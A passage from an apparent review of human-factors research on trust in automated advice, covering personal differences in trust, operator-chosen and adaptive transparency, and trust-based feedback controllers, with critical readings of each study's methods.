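| Learned trust | what the person already knows about such systems, and then how this one performs | prior knowledge before first use, the rest only during use |

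Suppose an operator is generally wary of machines but has heard good things about the Recommender. A questionnaire on the first morning would measure the effect of both, but not the extra trust the operator gains from seeing ten good recommendations in a row, or any change in trust on a mission with very little time.

Personal differences can also affect different steps between seeing a display and making a decision. Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, describe transparency as a process in which the system gives information, the user processes it and forms a mental model, and attitudes such as trust follow from that model. People who process information better should get more out of a fuller display, but a general liking for machines could raise trust by the same amount whatever the display contains.

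### Trust propensity

Trust propensity is a person's general tendency to trust automation before using a given system. Researchers usually measure it with a few statements about machines in general. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) cites earlier evidence that propensity influences how much people trust a particular system after using it. A manager might therefore hope to use a short questionnaire to identify operators who will ignore the Recommender.

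This works only if propensity predicts trust and trust predicts reliance. The link between trust and reliance is weak. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 in their student-support task, and Pharmer and colleagues found relatively low correlations between trust and compliance in both their ship experiments. Suppose propensity has a correlation of 0.4 with trust and affects reliance only through trust. Its correlation with reliance would be 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1, so it would explain only 1% of the variance in reliance.

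### The United States, Taiwan and Turkey

A comparison of three countries shows how dispositional trust can fail to predict reliance. In *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues tested 120 students each in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, which they chose to represent three types of culture from social psychology. According to the theory, people in "dignity" cultures such as the United States trust others until they have a reason not to, while people in "honour" cultures such as Turkey are slower to trust because they guard against being taken advantage of. People in "face" cultures such as Taiwan depend on stable hierarchies, so Chien and colleagues expected them to accept advice from an authoritative source even without understanding it.

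The students kept five uncrewed aircraft from colliding or flying into hazard areas while also identifying targets. Some had no help. The others had a conflict detector that was right 90% of the time, and saw its results in one of three ways:

- a mark on the map where the conflict would occur, so that the student could reroute the aircraft by hand
- an offer of a new route, which the student could accept with one click without seeing the route or the reason for it
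- both the mark and the offer.

Before the task, the American students reported the most trust in automation and the Turkish students the least, but these two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the offered routes. The Taiwanese students, whose initial trust was in between, accepted them most often.

The countries differed clearly when students saw only the offer. The American and Turkish students accepted about 5.5 routes on average, and the Taiwanese students accepted 11.3. When the conflict was also marked, the American and Turkish averages more than doubled and the Taiwanese average rose to 14.7. The remaining difference between the countries was not significant.

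Trust was less closely linked to acceptance when the students could see the conflict. The correlation was 0.30 with the offer alone and 0.09 (not significant) when the map also showed the conflict. With the offer alone, the correlation was strongest in Turkey (0.44), weaker in the United States (0.27) and not significant in Taiwan (0.17).

Chien and colleagues argue that people rely on trust to make up for information they cannot see. In their example, one thermostat displays the room temperature, the setting and whether the heating is on, so the user can predict what it will do. Another has only an on/off switch, so the user has to trust it.

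It is less certain that culture caused the differences. Each country's sample came from one university. The American students studied information science, while the others studied business. The Turkish students spent about 18 hours a week on a computer, compared with 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such explanations. They also tested the differences between countries separately for each display, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the mark on the map helped students from some countries more than others. Because the detector was usually right, accepting an offered route was usually the right choice. The experiment therefore shows that giving the reason can reduce disuse, but it provides little evidence about misuse.

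The result is still encouraging for designers whose systems will be used in several countries, because showing the conflict brought the groups closer together without any need to adapt the display to nationality. However, aircraft spent longer in hazard areas when students had both the mark and the offer than when they had only the offer.

### Expertise

In the X-ray baggage experiment, trust predicted compliance only among novices. This fits the idea that people use trust to fill in what they cannot see, since experts should then need it less.

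Expertise could strengthen or weaken the effect of transparency. An experienced operator may notice that the Recommender has left out the rain, which a novice would overlook even on the fuller screen. But the same operator may already know the right answer and have little use for the bar graphs. We can't tell which effect is stronger from the vehicle experiments, since most of the participants were students.

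A skill test or training record is a safer measure of expertise than people's own ratings, because people who claimed more knowledge in Frame and colleagues' delivery-truck experiment planned worse routes.

### Expecting automation to be perfect

Some people expect a machine either to work perfectly or to be useless, which researchers call the perfect automation schema. In 2015, Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire that measures two parts of it separately: high expectations, the belief that automation is nearly always right, and all-or-none thinking, the belief that a system that makes mistakes is broken. They found that people who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after an aid's errors, but people with high expectations did not. An operator prone to all-or-none thinking may see the Recommender miss the rain once and conclude that it doesn't work, although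 it is right 75% of the time.

Most people lose more trust after an error than they gain after a success. Yang, Schemanske and Searle measured this with 75 people, who looked at a long series of pictures and then completed 40 memory trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid.

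The aid's errors lowered trust more than its correct recommendations raised it, but the size of the change also depended on whether the person's own answers were right. Trust fell more after an error if the person's final answer was also wrong, and rose more after a correct recommendation if the person's first answer had been wrong.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a medical system that wrongly tells two patients they don't need a colonoscopy. One insists on having it anyway, and doctors find and remove dangerous growths. The other cannot afford it and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, but the results suggest that the second patient would lose more trust in it.

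Two operators can see the same right and wrong recommendations and come to trust the Recommender to different degrees, because each may catch different errors. A questionnaire given before first use cannot predict this part of the difference.

### Three patterns of trust over time

Other researchers have looked for types of people whose trust develops differently. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Associations between Trust Dynamics and Personal Characteristics*, asked 130 people to complete questionnaires on 28 characteristics, then had them search 100 sites for threats with the help of drones. At each site, participants had ten seconds to keep a drifting circle centred with a joystick and to check four photographs for a person, but they could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear", and participants could accept this without checking or switch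 to the photographs to check for themselves. The detector was right at between 62% and 70% of the sites, depending on the group. After each site, participants rated their trust in the detector, and the researchers converted the ratings to values from 0 to 1.

Chung and Yang compared these ratings with a mathematical model of how trust changes:

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

α stands for a person's good experience with automation and β for their bad experience. Each success by the system adds wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. The researchers estimated wˢ, wᶠ and the starting values of α and β separately for each participant.

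If someone starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and wˢ is 1 and wᶠ is 2, predicted trust is 0.60. A success would raise it to 0.64 and a failure would lower it to 0.50, so errors count for more. If the same person had a longer history, with α = 60 and β = 40, a failure would lower trust only from 0.60 to 0.59. The model therefore also reflects the finding that trust becomes more stable with experience.

A clustering algorithm then grouped the participants by their overall level of trust and by how far their ratings strayed from the model's predictions. It found three groups:

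- 91 "Bayesian decision makers", whose ratings followed the model and were fairly high
- 25 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low
- 14 "oscillators", whose trust went up and down so much that the model predicted it badly.

Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking the photographs. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had found the same three groups in an earlier experiment, *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. In it, 45 people searched 100 houses with a drone that advised whether to send in an armoured robot first. The oscillators were significantly more frustrated than the Bayesian decision makers.

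The group names can be misleading. The model predicted the trust of Bhat and colleagues' disbelievers well, so they too were updating their trust in a regular way, though they may have given more weight to errors. With a system that is right 70% of the time, the model's trust value approaches 0.54 for someone with wˢ = 1 and wᶠ = 2, but 0.32 for someone with wᶠ = 5. The boundary between Bayesian decision makers and disbelievers may therefore divide a continuous range of trust levels.

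Disbelievers do not necessarily trust too little. In the group with the 62% detector, only eight of the 44 "Danger" alerts were real. Participants were therefore right to stop believing these alerts, and those whose trust remained high may have overtrusted the detector.

### Predicting a person's type

Seven of the 28 characteristics differed significantly between the groups. Their averages were:

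| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the system to improve their work (out of 7) | 5.73 | 5.24 | 6.07 |
| Expects automation to be nearly perfect (out of 5) | 1.88 | 1.55 | 2.14 |
| Neuroticism (out of 5) | 2.67 | 3.09 | 2.61 |
| Extraversion (out of 5) | 2.99 | 2.74 | 3.54 |
| Intellect, or broad interests and imagination (out of 5) | 3.77 | 3.57 | 4.23 |
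| Positive mood (out of 5) | 2.80 | 2.75 | 3.37 |
| Traditional views of gender (out of 5) | 1.81 | 1.68 | 2.38 |

Trust propensity was among the 28 characteristics but not among these seven, and it just missed significance in Bhat and colleagues' experiment (p = 0.06). With 28 comparisons, one or two would probably reach significance by chance, and the results for extraversion (p = 0.050) and neuroticism (p = 0.046) were borderline. The most credible finding is that disbelievers expect less of automation, because Bhat and colleagues found it too. Disbelievers were also less extraverted than oscillators in both studies.

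The researchers then tested whether these seven characteristics could predict a person's group. They trained five algorithms on 80% of the participants and tested them on the remaining 26 people. Four of the algorithms, including the one the researchers preferred, classified 73% of those people correctly.

The algorithms classified 19 of the 26 people in the test correctly, only about one more than they would have by always guessing the largest group. That group, the Bayesian decision makers, made up 70% of all participants, and so about 18 of the 26. The preferred algorithm's F1 score, which combines how many members of each group it finds with how many of its guesses are right, was 0.64 when averaged over the groups in proportion to their size. Always guessing the largest group would score about 0.57. An algorithm that recognised all 18 Bayesian decision makers and only one of the other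 eight people would also get 19 right and score 0.64.

The researchers' preferred algorithm correctly identified 20 of the 25 disbelievers and 12 of the 14 oscillators, but these totals include the people whose data trained it. The researchers also chose the seven characteristics by comparing all 130 participants, so information about the test group influenced the choice. Predictions for new people would probably be less accurate. For now, a manager cannot use this questionnaire to identify the operators who will become disbelievers.

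### Attention control and the benefit of transparency

The differences so far concern how much people trust a system. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) asked whether some people benefit more than others from a transparent display. Attention control is the ability to stay focused on what matters for a task and ignore the rest.

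Participants did the vehicle task and received recommendations with no, medium or high transparency. People with higher attention control used the advice more accurately when the display showed more of the reasoning, but those with lower attention control did not benefit.

This fits the way the high-transparency screen works. To catch the missing rain symbol, an operator has to find the rain on the map, remember which vehicle it affects, look for the symbol above the correct bar and ignore the green border around the wrong one, all within the time limit. An operator whose attention slips during one of these steps has seen the reasoning but cannot use it. The average benefit in the vehicle experiments may therefore combine a larger gain for some students with no gain for others.

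The cause may be broader than attention, because people who control their attention well also tend to do better on tests of reasoning and working memory, and either ability could help with the graphs. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their finding may matter for choosing and training operators as well as for designing displays. Training seems the more promising of these, because practice with the high-transparency screen made a difference in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments. Once looking in the right places becomes routine, reading the screen may demand less attention. But nobody has shown that practice closes the gap between people with higher and lower attention control.

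*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study in a different setting, found that personal differences mattered. In its two experiments, participants led a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. The researchers tested participants' spatial skills and working memory, and used questionnaires to measure their attention control and their tendency to become complacent about automation.

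In the first experiment, participants had information only about the route they were on. Seeing the agent's reasons made them less complacent. The researchers judged complacency partly by how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency. Performance, trust and situation awareness differed notably with people's personal characteristics. Wright and colleagues conclude that when people already know a lot about the situation, such characteristics may influence results more than access to the agent's reasoning does.

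People who can see both routes need the agent's reasons less, because they can compare the routes themselves, though how well they do so will depend on their abilities. But a finding that some people do better overall is not evidence that they benefit more from transparency. The researchers also looked at several characteristics and many outcomes, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

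### Who needs a different display

Whether wary and overtrusting people should see different amounts of information depends on how each group responds to the display. Suppose that wary operators accept 80% of the correct recommendations with a low-transparency screen and 84% with a high-transparency one, while more trusting operators accept 90% and 94%. Trust then predicts reliance very well, but both groups gain four percentage points, so both should have the high-transparency screen. If cost doesn't matter, different levels make sense only when the best level for one group is not the best for the other.

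No study has shown that trust propensity, all-or-none thinking or the three patterns of trust change the effect of transparency. Chung and Yang gave all their participants the same kind of display, so their experiment shows who trusted the detector but not who would have gained from an explanation. The evidence on countries comes closer, since marking the conflict raised acceptance in every group, but more among the American and Turkish students than among the Taiwanese. Attention control is the only one of these differences that researchers have directly shown to change the effect of transparency. People with lower attention control did not benefit from the fuller display, but that does not mean it harmed them. A designer can therefore give everyone the fuller display unless it takes time or space from other work, and look for a simpler way to present the same reasons to those who struggle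 with it.

People who trust a system too much may still need different help from people who trust it too little. In the vehicle experiments, the high-transparency screen mainly helped students accept good advice, which is the help that people with too little trust need. Hiding the system's reasoning from overtrusting operators would remove their best chance of noticing an error. Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that these operators might gain more from seeing the system fail in training.

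Chung and Yang's team suggest using a questionnaire to identify likely disbelievers and encouraging them to use a reliable system, and taking extra measures against overtrust when the system is unreliable and the user is likely to trust it. But the predictions are barely better than guessing, so much of this help would go to the wrong people. Designers would do better to track how an operator's trust and reliance change during use and compare them with the system's actual reliability, because low trust can be a mistake with a reliable system but good judgement with an unreliable one.

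## Letting users choose the level of transparency

If designers can't predict which operators need the fuller display, they can let operators choose, which is called adaptable transparency. In the vehicle task, a button could switch the low-transparency screen to the high-transparency one for the current mission. Vogl and colleagues recommended offering Army aviators transparency on request.

### The case for choice

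Tatasciore and colleagues base their main argument on theories of attention in which people are more likely to look at information, and process it more deeply, when they expect it to be valuable. Operators who press the button presumably expect to learn something, so they may study the bar graphs more carefully than operators who see them on every mission. This might help operators reject wrong advice, which the fixed high-transparency screen has not reliably helped them do.

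Letting users choose also spares them information they do not want. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) recommends starting with a simple display and adding detail only on request. A doctor might first see a patient's predicted risk, then ask for the facts that contributed most to the prediction, and then for similar patients and their outcomes.

These arguments predict different results. If choice only removes unwanted information, it should save time and effort, but people should be no more accurate than with a permanent full display, unless that display sometimes confuses them. Any further gain in accuracy would have to come from people using information better because they asked for it.

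### Why people might not ask

People often skip explanations that are already in front of them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 online participants who gave their own answer in the student-support task before seeing the system's answer. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They took about half as long over the final decision when the system's answer matched their first one as when it differed.

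One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. 87% of the participants shown that explanation did not follow the instruction, though the experimenters later decided that they had hidden it too well. Quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones, so a glance may often have been enough. But people who barely read an explanation on the screen are unlikely to look for one, especially when the advice matches their own guess.

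People may also misjudge how useful an explanation would be. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies a framework by Sharot and Sunstein, in which people seek information they expect to help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding. Any of these expectations can be wrong. An operator who has used the Recommender for weeks may wrongly believe there is nothing left to learn about it. Another may avoid reading about its limitations because the limitations are worrying. People can also seek more explanation than is useful, for example by studying the reasons for a forecast they can do nothing to change.

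Beretta and Rinzivillo's account is theoretical, but Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found something similar in a lending experiment. Participants decided who should receive a real $10,000 loan and could consult an AI system's risk predictions. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the predictions but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to avoid explanations when they knew that these might involve race and gender. The difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones. These participants seem to have avoided information that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable.

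Chan's other experiment removed the conflict between profit and fairness. An AI system labelled a loan "high risk", perhaps because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because participants would now have good reason to doubt the label if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when they received guidance on why the two pieces of information were useful together.

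An operator could make the same mistake. Someone who has noticed rain on the map may feel well informed and see less need for the bar graphs, even though the rain is the reason to check them.

### Two experiments with a choice of screen

Tatasciore and colleagues tested adaptable transparency in the two newer vehicle experiments, both with the 80% reliable Recommender. In each experiment, students completed 50 missions in which they could choose the screen and 50 with each fixed screen.

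In the first experiment, students rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 after the six-second preview and then had to choose a screen before the advice appeared. On high-risk missions, mistakes cost them more of their bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. In the second experiment, the low-transparency screen appeared by default, and students could click a button at any time to see the high-transparency one. Students did not rate difficulty, and the stakes were the same on every mission.

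| | First experiment (73 students) | Second experiment (88 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with the high screen chosen | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 16% | 24% |
| Students who always chose it | 5.5% | 14% |
| Hit rate with choice, against fixed low | higher (91% against 88%) | higher (d = 0.25) |
| Hit rate with choice, against fixed high | no reliable difference | no reliable difference (p = .053) |
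| Correct rejection rate and d′ | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Time for a correct decision | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

Students chose the high screen for missions they found difficult. In the first experiment, those who used both screens gave an average difficulty rating of 5.5 to the missions on which they chose the high screen, and 3.9 to the others. In the second, 63% of the students who had used the button said they had based their choice on difficulty. Risk made little difference, as students chose the high screen on 40% of the high-risk missions and 37% of the low-risk ones (p = .10).

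Letting students choose the screen did not help them tell good advice from bad any better than either fixed screen did. Their hit rate was higher than with the low screen, but by about as much as partial use of the high screen would produce. In the first experiment, if the high screen's gain of four percentage points were the same on every mission, using it on 39% of them would raise the hit rate from 88% to about 89.6%. The students reached 91%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

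The effects on workload and trust were also small or inconsistent. In the first experiment, students reported more workload after missions in which they could choose the transparency level than after missions in which they could not, perhaps because choosing takes effort. The second experiment, which measured workload after every mission, found no reliable difference. In that experiment, trust was slightly higher with a choice than with the fixed low-transparency screen (d = 0.24), but no higher than with the fixed high-transparency one.

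### Why the experiments don't settle the matter

These were the two vehicle experiments in which even the fixed high-transparency screen did not reliably raise d′. If the fuller information did little to help these students, letting them choose when to see it could not help much more.

Participants in a pilot study were more reluctant to select the high-transparency screen than expected, so the experimenters removed the added clutter and loading delay from the final version. This was a sensible way to get students to use the option, but it also removed the drawbacks that choice is supposed to reduce, leaving students little to gain by turning the information off. Choice might be more useful in a cockpit where a detailed explanation would cover another instrument.

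Practice further complicates the comparison. In the last block of the second experiment, where the fixed high-transparency screen did help, results with a choice did not differ reliably from those with either fixed screen. Students who were offered the choice in their first block had to decide when to use a screen they knew mainly from a presentation. Experienced operators might choose differently because they know better which missions they get wrong, or they might have learned to ignore the button.

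The experiments cannot show whether the students asked for too little transparency. Students chose the high screen on harder missions, so comparing their accuracy with and without it would make the screen look worse than it is. Researchers could avoid this bias by granting a random half of the requests and comparing the results. They could also show the high screen on the same missions to people who had not asked for it. If those who had requested it caught more errors, this would support the idea that people process information more deeply when they ask for it.

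### An earlier study of information on request

The evidence for letting users choose looks better in an earlier study, *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020). The workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018) include an early report with more detail. In that report, 36 students used uncrewed vehicles to protect sites on land and at sea. A planning agent offered two plans, and the student had to pick the better one or reject both.

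The agent could show what it had perceived, what it had inferred from this, and what it predicted would happen. Some students opened whichever of these they wanted, in any order. The others had to go through all three in a fixed order for every decision.

Students who could choose the level of transparency took about 15% less time than those who could not (p = .04) and trusted the agent more (4.04 against 3.66, p = .01). They were right in 55% of cases, compared with 51% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .31). Usability ratings also showed no clear difference between the groups.

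According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the students who could choose asked for more information on 68% of trials, compared with 39% and 43% in the vehicle experiments. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. In Vered and colleagues' experiment, participants who asked for nothing saw the plans without any explanation, whereas the low-transparency vehicle screen shows how much weight the program gives each capability. The planning task was also harder, since even the better group got almost half the decisions wrong. If people ask for help when a decision looks difficult, they should ask more often in the planning task.

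The planning study's comparison also made it easier for choice to do better, because stepping through every explanation takes time even when a person needs only one, whereas the high-transparency vehicle screen shows everything at once. The study is therefore good evidence against forcing people through a fixed sequence, but it provides little evidence on whether choice beats a well-designed permanent display.

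### Asking for the advice itself

A system can also withhold its recommendation until the user asks. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as a mild way to make people think for themselves. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the cases.

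Some participants saw the suggestion and its reasons immediately. In three other designs, they had to click to see them, give their own answer first or wait 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues combined the results for these three designs:

| | No AI system | Suggestion at once | Suggestion on request or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient picked, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient picked when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
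| System's wrong ingredient picked | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced misuse, but overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the system was right. The designs did not differ significantly, but this does not establish that a button works as well as answering first. The button in this comparison also revealed the advice and its reasons together, whereas the button in the vehicle experiments revealed only the reasons, so the operator could accept Plan A without seeing them.

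People who liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the system was wrong, so asking users which version they prefer may lead a designer to choose one that encourages misuse. The benefit of the three designs may also depend on how much people enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the system was wrong, people high in this trait made the best replacement more often with the three designs (11% against 2%). The gain for people low in it was smaller and not statistically significant (6% against 3%). However, both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient, which makes the advantage for people high in the trait less clear.

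### Defaults, prompts and cues to difficulty

For a screen like the Recommender's, the fuller version is the safer default. It has saved time and effort on average, and when the simple screen was the default, almost a quarter of the students never opened the fuller one. Operators who find the fuller screen distracting could still switch it off, although neither vehicle experiment tested a fuller default with that option. A simple default makes more sense when the explanation is long or hides something else the operator needs.

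Some information should not be optional. The loan officers in Chan's study had a financial reason not to look at the explanations, and borrowers stood to lose as a result. If an explanation is meant to protect someone other than the user, the user's preference is a poor guide to whether to show it.

General reminders to check the display did not improve people's use of the vehicle advice. Chan's results suggest that teaching people what they can learn from an explanation may help more. For example, trainers could show operators several missions in which a missing rain symbol reveals a bad recommendation. The system could also open its explanation whenever the operator's first answer differs from its own, since people spend the most time on explanations in those cases. But this requires operators to answer before seeing the advice, which made people accept more wrong advice in one of Spillner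 and colleagues' experiments, and it would not help when the operator and the system make the same mistake.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest telling operators how difficult each mission is, possibly based on their own past results without help. If an operator working alone is right on 95% of missions where one capability has most of the weight, but on only 70% of those where two count equally, the system could recommend the fuller screen for the second kind. This would help operators who overestimate themselves, but it would not show when the advice is wrong, because the Recommender can miss the rain on an easy mission too. An operator could catch that error by working out the answer, but not if they treat the absence of a warning as permission to accept Plan A.

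## Setting the level from an estimate of the user's trust

An operator who accepts Plan A because no warning appeared trusts the Recommender too much at that moment. A system with adaptive transparency tries to detect such moments and changes how much information it shows, without waiting for the operator to ask.

The system records what the user does, estimates the user's trust from those actions, chooses a transparency level, and repeats the cycle as the user responds. In the vehicle task, for example, an operator might accept ten recommendations in a row, each within three seconds. The estimate of trust would rise, and the system could show the high-transparency screen for the next mission. If the operator then took longer or picked Plan B, the estimate would fall, and the system could return to the simpler screen.

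### A robot's advice on armour

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built such a loop at Purdue University. Online participants searched 15 simulated buildings per mission as fast as they could, and each building had a 50% chance of containing gunmen. Before entering each building, they chose light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 seconds in heavy armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds to an injury.

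A robot surveyed each building first and recommended one kind of armour. It was right 70% of the time, which the participants did not know. Its report had three transparency levels:

- low: whether the robot had detected gunmen, and which armour it recommended
- medium: also a bar showing how much danger its sensors had measured
- high: also seven thermal images from inside the building.

The thermal images are evidence that people can judge for themselves, unlike the Recommender's bar graphs, which show the program's own calculation. Because the images take time to look at, Akash and colleagues wanted a controller, a program that chooses the transparency level for each building, to show them only when they were worth the time.

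To find out how people respond to each level, the researchers first had every participant complete one mission at each, in random order. They excluded 25 of the 221 people who finished because they had taken more than about 40 seconds on at least one response.

### Trust and workload as hidden states

The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical method for making a series of decisions when the current state can't be observed directly. The controller keeps a probability for each possible state and updates it as evidence comes in. The chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state and the action taken, and each step brings a reward or a penalty.

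In this case, the hidden states are the participant's trust and workload, each either low or high. The evidence for them is whether the participant agrees with the recommendation and how quickly they respond. The controller can change only the transparency level, but the model also accounts for which armour the robot recommends and whether its previous advice was right. Akash and colleagues assume that trust affects only agreement and that workload affects only response time.

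The model's probabilities are estimates from the first experiment. A new participant has an 87% chance of starting with high trust. People with high trust agree with 97.87% of recommendations, and people with low trust disagree with 99.71%. The average response takes about 0.7 seconds when workload is low and 3.0 seconds when it is high.

In most situations, the high transparency level was the most likely to move people from high trust to low trust. Akash and colleagues think this is because the images helped people notice when the robot was wrong. The high level was also the most likely to keep workload high. The medium level was better than the low level at reducing high workload, possibly because the low level's bare recommendation left some people unsure what to do.

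The researchers fitted a single model to the pooled data of 196 people. The controller updates its estimate from each participant's own choices, but the model assumes that everyone's trust rises and falls at the same rates, so it does not capture differences like those between Chung and Yang's disbelievers and oscillators.

### One update of the trust estimate

Suppose the controller estimates an 87% chance that a participant's trust is high, and the robot then recommends heavy armour. The controller updates this estimate in two steps.

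First, the model predicts how the recommendation changes trust. According to Akash and colleagues, the chance that a user's trust will be high after a heavy-armour recommendation is more than 91%. If we use 91% for all users, whether their trust was high or low beforehand, the estimated probability of high trust rises from 87% to 91%.

Then the participant makes a choice. If they reject the advice and take light armour, the controller compares how likely this is under each state:

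P(high trust) = (0.91 × 0.0213) / (0.91 × 0.0213 + 0.09 × 0.9971) ≈ 0.18

A single disagreement therefore lowers the estimate from 91% to 18%. If the participant had agreed, the estimate would have risen above 99.9%.

The estimate changes this much because the model's trust states are almost the same as agreeing and disagreeing. It also recovers faster than most people would expect an attitude to change. If the robot recommends heavy armour again at the next building, the first step returns the estimate to 91%.

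### The reward and the three policies

The controller needs a goal as well as an estimate. Akash and colleagues measured the cost of each decision by the seconds it takes:

| | No gunmen | Gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 | 23 |
| Heavy armour | 7 | 7 |

With these penalties and a robot that is right 70% of the time, following its advice to wear light armour carries an average penalty of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 for wearing heavy armour. When the robot recommends heavy armour, the average penalty is 7 seconds for following the advice and 17 for rejecting it. Someone who saw only the recommendations would do best to wear heavy armour every time. The model therefore rewards low trust when the robot recommends light armour and high trust when it recommends heavy armour.

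The total reward also includes the time that people take to decide:

total reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

Both rewards are negative numbers of seconds, and ζ sets their relative weight. For each state, the controller works out which level would bring the best total over the coming buildings, with later buildings counting slightly less. It then weights these results by its current probabilities for the states and picks the level with the highest value. The researchers tried three values of ζ:

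| | ζ = 0.50 | ζ = 0.91 | ζ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second lost through a decision counts as much as | 1 second of response time | about 10 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Levels used | mostly medium, never high | high when trust is very probably high | high more often |

With ζ at 0.50, the controller chose the low level mainly when the robot recommended heavy armour, its last advice had been right, and the participant probably had high trust and low workload. In that situation, the low level was the most likely to keep trust high.

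### Results against fixed levels

Akash and colleagues tested the policies in two more experiments. In one, 100 people each completed three missions, one with the fixed high level, one with ζ at 0.50 and one with ζ at 0.95. In the other, 97 people used the fixed medium level, the fixed high level and the policy with ζ at 0.91.

Among the fixed levels, people made the best decisions with the high level, followed by medium and then low, but they responded faster with the low and medium levels. The adaptive policies fell between the fixed low and high levels in both decision quality and response time, and moved closer to the high level as ζ increased. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with the fixed medium level but took longer.

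Akash and colleagues see the benefit as control over the trade-off, since an engineer can choose ζ to suit the job. But a display that switched between levels at random would probably also score between the extremes, so the experiments don't show that estimating trust helped. A better test would give a second group the same sequence of levels as the adaptive group, regardless of how the second group behaved. If the adaptive group did better, the timing of the changes must have mattered.

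The model may also undervalue the images. Its reward calculation assumes that agreement depends only on trust, and that the chance of the advice being right depends only on which armour the robot recommends. A participant who sees a gunman in a thermal image and rejects that one recommendation therefore counts as having low trust. The calculation omits the benefit of telling good advice from bad within each kind of recommendation, which is the main thing the images could help people do.

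Akash and colleagues point out another weakness. They fitted the model to missions in which the level stayed the same, but the adaptive controller sometimes changed it rapidly from one building to the next. The model does not account for how such changes affect people.

### Changing the explanation when trust is low or high

A system can ask users to rate their trust instead of inferring it from their behaviour. *Adjust for Trust*, by Srinivasan and Thomason, used this approach in two tasks. Laypeople answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. In each of 30 cases, participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

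People's trust rating after one case predicted what they did in the next. When a doctor's first answer differed from the system's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the experiments, the correlation between trust and how often people switched to the system's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95.

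These correlations are not comparable with the much lower 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled the cases of all participants, sorted them by trust rating and correlated the averages for each rating, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Pooling also mixes differences between people with the link that an adaptive system needs, between changes in one person's trust and that person's next decision. Even if that link is weak, the correlations could be high because some people always trust the system more and switch more often than others.

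The researchers then changed the system's behaviour whenever the last rating was below 5 or above 8. A supporting explanation gave reasons for the system's answer, and a counter-explanation gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Each version of the science task had 30 people per group, and the diagnosis task had 20 doctors per group. At the moments when the system stepped in, the effects compared with an unchanging system were:

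| What the system did | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | trust below 5 | disuse 13–31% lower, accuracy 10–19% higher |
| Counter-explanation | trust above 8 | misuse 10–23% lower, accuracy 8–20% higher |
| "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds | trust below 5 | no clear benefit |
| 10-second wait before the final answer | trust above 8 | less misuse, higher accuracy |

The researchers tested the last two only on the science questions. Using both kinds of explanation in the same session gave the highest accuracy. Showing them all the time worked less well, and giving the doctors supporting explanations on every case made them less accurate.

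A further experiment replaced the simulated system with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, and gave it the participants' trust ratings. It showed reasons for its answer when trust was low and, where it had generated any, reasons for the other answer when trust was high. With 30 people in each group, the results were:

| | Same assistance throughout | Assistance adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
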